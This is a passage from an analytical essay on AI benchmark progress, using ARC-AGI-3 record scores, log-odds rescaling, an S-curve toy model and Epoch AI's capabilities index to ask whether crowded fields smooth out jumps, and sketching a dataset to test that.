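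The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark of 2026 is a more recent test, in a field with far more money and people than either contest had. It consists of small puzzle games without instructions, so a program has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can do this without special knowledge.

When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1 percent. The best score was 0.37 percent according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, and 0.50 percent according to ARC Prize's April revision of its paper. By September the record was 62.7 percent, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Two rival companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, had raised it in several steps. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reports the first two new records, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports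 the third.

| Record holder | Company | Score | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March) | Anthropic | 0.50% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 1.5% | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7.8% | 6.3 | 1.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | Anthropic | 30.2% | 22.4 | 1.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | OpenAI | 62.7% | 32.5 | 1.4 |

AI Impacts' rule would not count the last two steps as large jumps in a very crowded field, although they look like it in points. The record rose by 7.3 points in the four months or less before Opus 5, or at least 1.8 points a month, so Opus 5's gain equaled at most about a year of progress. At that rate, a ten-year jump would take about 220 points on a scale that ends at 100, so no jump on a benchmark this new, with progress this fast, can pass a threshold set in years.

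The last column of the table uses a different scale:

log-odds = ln(score ÷ (100 − score))

On this scale, going from 1 percent to 2 counts about as much as going from 50 to 67, and the four gains are nearly equal. This suggests that much of the apparent jump comes from the choice of scale. It doesn't prove that progress was steady over time, because the records came at unequal intervals, with Astra only about six weeks after Opus 5. AlexNet's jump remains after the same conversion, at nearly five times the previous year's gain.

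The scoring formula exaggerates late gains even more. A program's score on each level is the ratio of the number of actions a person needed to the number the program needed, squared and capped at 100 percent. Halving its number of actions therefore raises a program's score from 1 percent to 4 percent if it had needed ten times as many as a person, but from 25 percent to 100 percent if it had needed twice as many.

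The way ARC Prize ran the models also affected their scores. In July 2026, OpenAI published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*. One setting let the model keep its earlier reasoning, which ARC Prize's software had discarded after every action, and the other summarised old material instead of cutting it off. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol reached 38.3 percent with these settings, compared with its official 7.8 percent. That is nearly five times the official score rather than triple, so the two comparisons may have used different sets of games. Either way, an existing model could have scored far higher than its official result.

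Astra's score also depends on the software around it. EconoTimes (2026) reports that ARC Prize recorded another score, 99.9 percent, using an adapter for OpenAI's own features. The lower figure is better for comparing companies.

Opus 5's jump may have been partly specific to ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize credits the model's better reasoning, but The Decoder points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of the games had become public, and could have trained it on similar puzzles. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 only tied with two other models and improved on its predecessor by much less than it did on ARC-AGI-3. Anthropic's Fable-class models had scored around 20 percent on ARC-AGI-3. If we count them, Opus 5's lead shrinks from 22 points to about 10.

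### Why a broad index stays smooth

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a Capabilities Index, which shows much steadier progress. Between February 2024 and June 2026 the lead changed hands 17 times, or about once every seven weeks. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. It rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, only slightly faster than that trend, while the ARC-AGI-3 record went from almost nothing to 62.7 percent.

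Both patterns can come from the same steady improvement. Suppose a model's general ability rises by one unit every quarter, and its score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

score = 100 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

On a benchmark with a difficulty of 5, the scores are as follows.

| Quarter | Ability | Score | Gain since the last row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.7% | – |
| 2 | 2 | 4.7% | 4 points |
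| 4 | 4 | 26.9% | 22 points |
| 6 | 6 | 73.1% | 46 points |
| 8 | 8 | 95.3% | 22 points |

Somebody who saw only the benchmark would report a breakthrough between the fourth and sixth quarters. An index that combined easy and hard benchmarks would rise steadily, because scores on different benchmarks would rise steeply at different times. Designers of new benchmarks often choose tasks that current models can't do, so a new benchmark starts near the bottom of the curve, before the steep part.

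Long quiet periods on old benchmarks are not evidence that crowds smooth progress, because a record near its ceiling can't jump however many teams are competing. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied 60 language benchmarks and found that nearly half were saturated, meaning that the top models were close to the best score anyone had reached and too close together to rank reliably. Older benchmarks were saturated more often.

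The lead on Epoch AI's index changes often, as the few-competitors hypothesis would predict for a crowded field. The index's steadiness is weaker support, because combining many benchmarks would hide jumps on individual benchmarks even if they were common. It is still evidence against a sudden advance on most of the benchmarks at once, which would have made the index jump too.

### A dataset that could test the hypothesis

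A proper test needs many contests, chosen without regard to their results. For example, researchers could take every yearly contest at a list of conferences, including those with only two or three teams. They would count the competitors in each round from the previous year's entries and papers, before looking at the new scores, because a later count would include teams that a jump had attracted. They could record approaches and spending in the same way to test the different versions of the hypothesis set out earlier.

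They would also need to measure every jump by the same rule and choose the measure in advance. Commenters on *A prior for technological discontinuities* disagreed about whether the language model GPT-3 was a jump in 2020. It had 175 billion adjustable weights, about ten times as many as the largest earlier model, but its error at predicting text seemed to follow the existing trend. One commenter wanted to separate jumps in technology from jumps in investment, which also requires a record of what each team spent.

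AI Impacts' count of years could serve as the rule if the researchers made three changes. They should leave out rounds in which the ceiling made a jump impossible, report the result on more than one scale, and separately record large gains after long flat periods. They should also keep the testing conditions constant, though the ARC-AGI-3 scores show that this is difficult.

The number of rounds required depends on how much difference a crowd makes. A standard approximation for comparing two rates, p₁ and p₂, is

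rounds in each group = 7.84 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The factor 7.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. If large jumps occur in 10 percent of rounds in crowded contests and 30 percent in uncrowded ones, researchers need about 59 rounds of each kind. If the rates are 10 and 20 percent, they need 196 of each. Rounds of the same contest resemble one another, so the true requirement would be higher, and the rounds should come from dozens of different contests.
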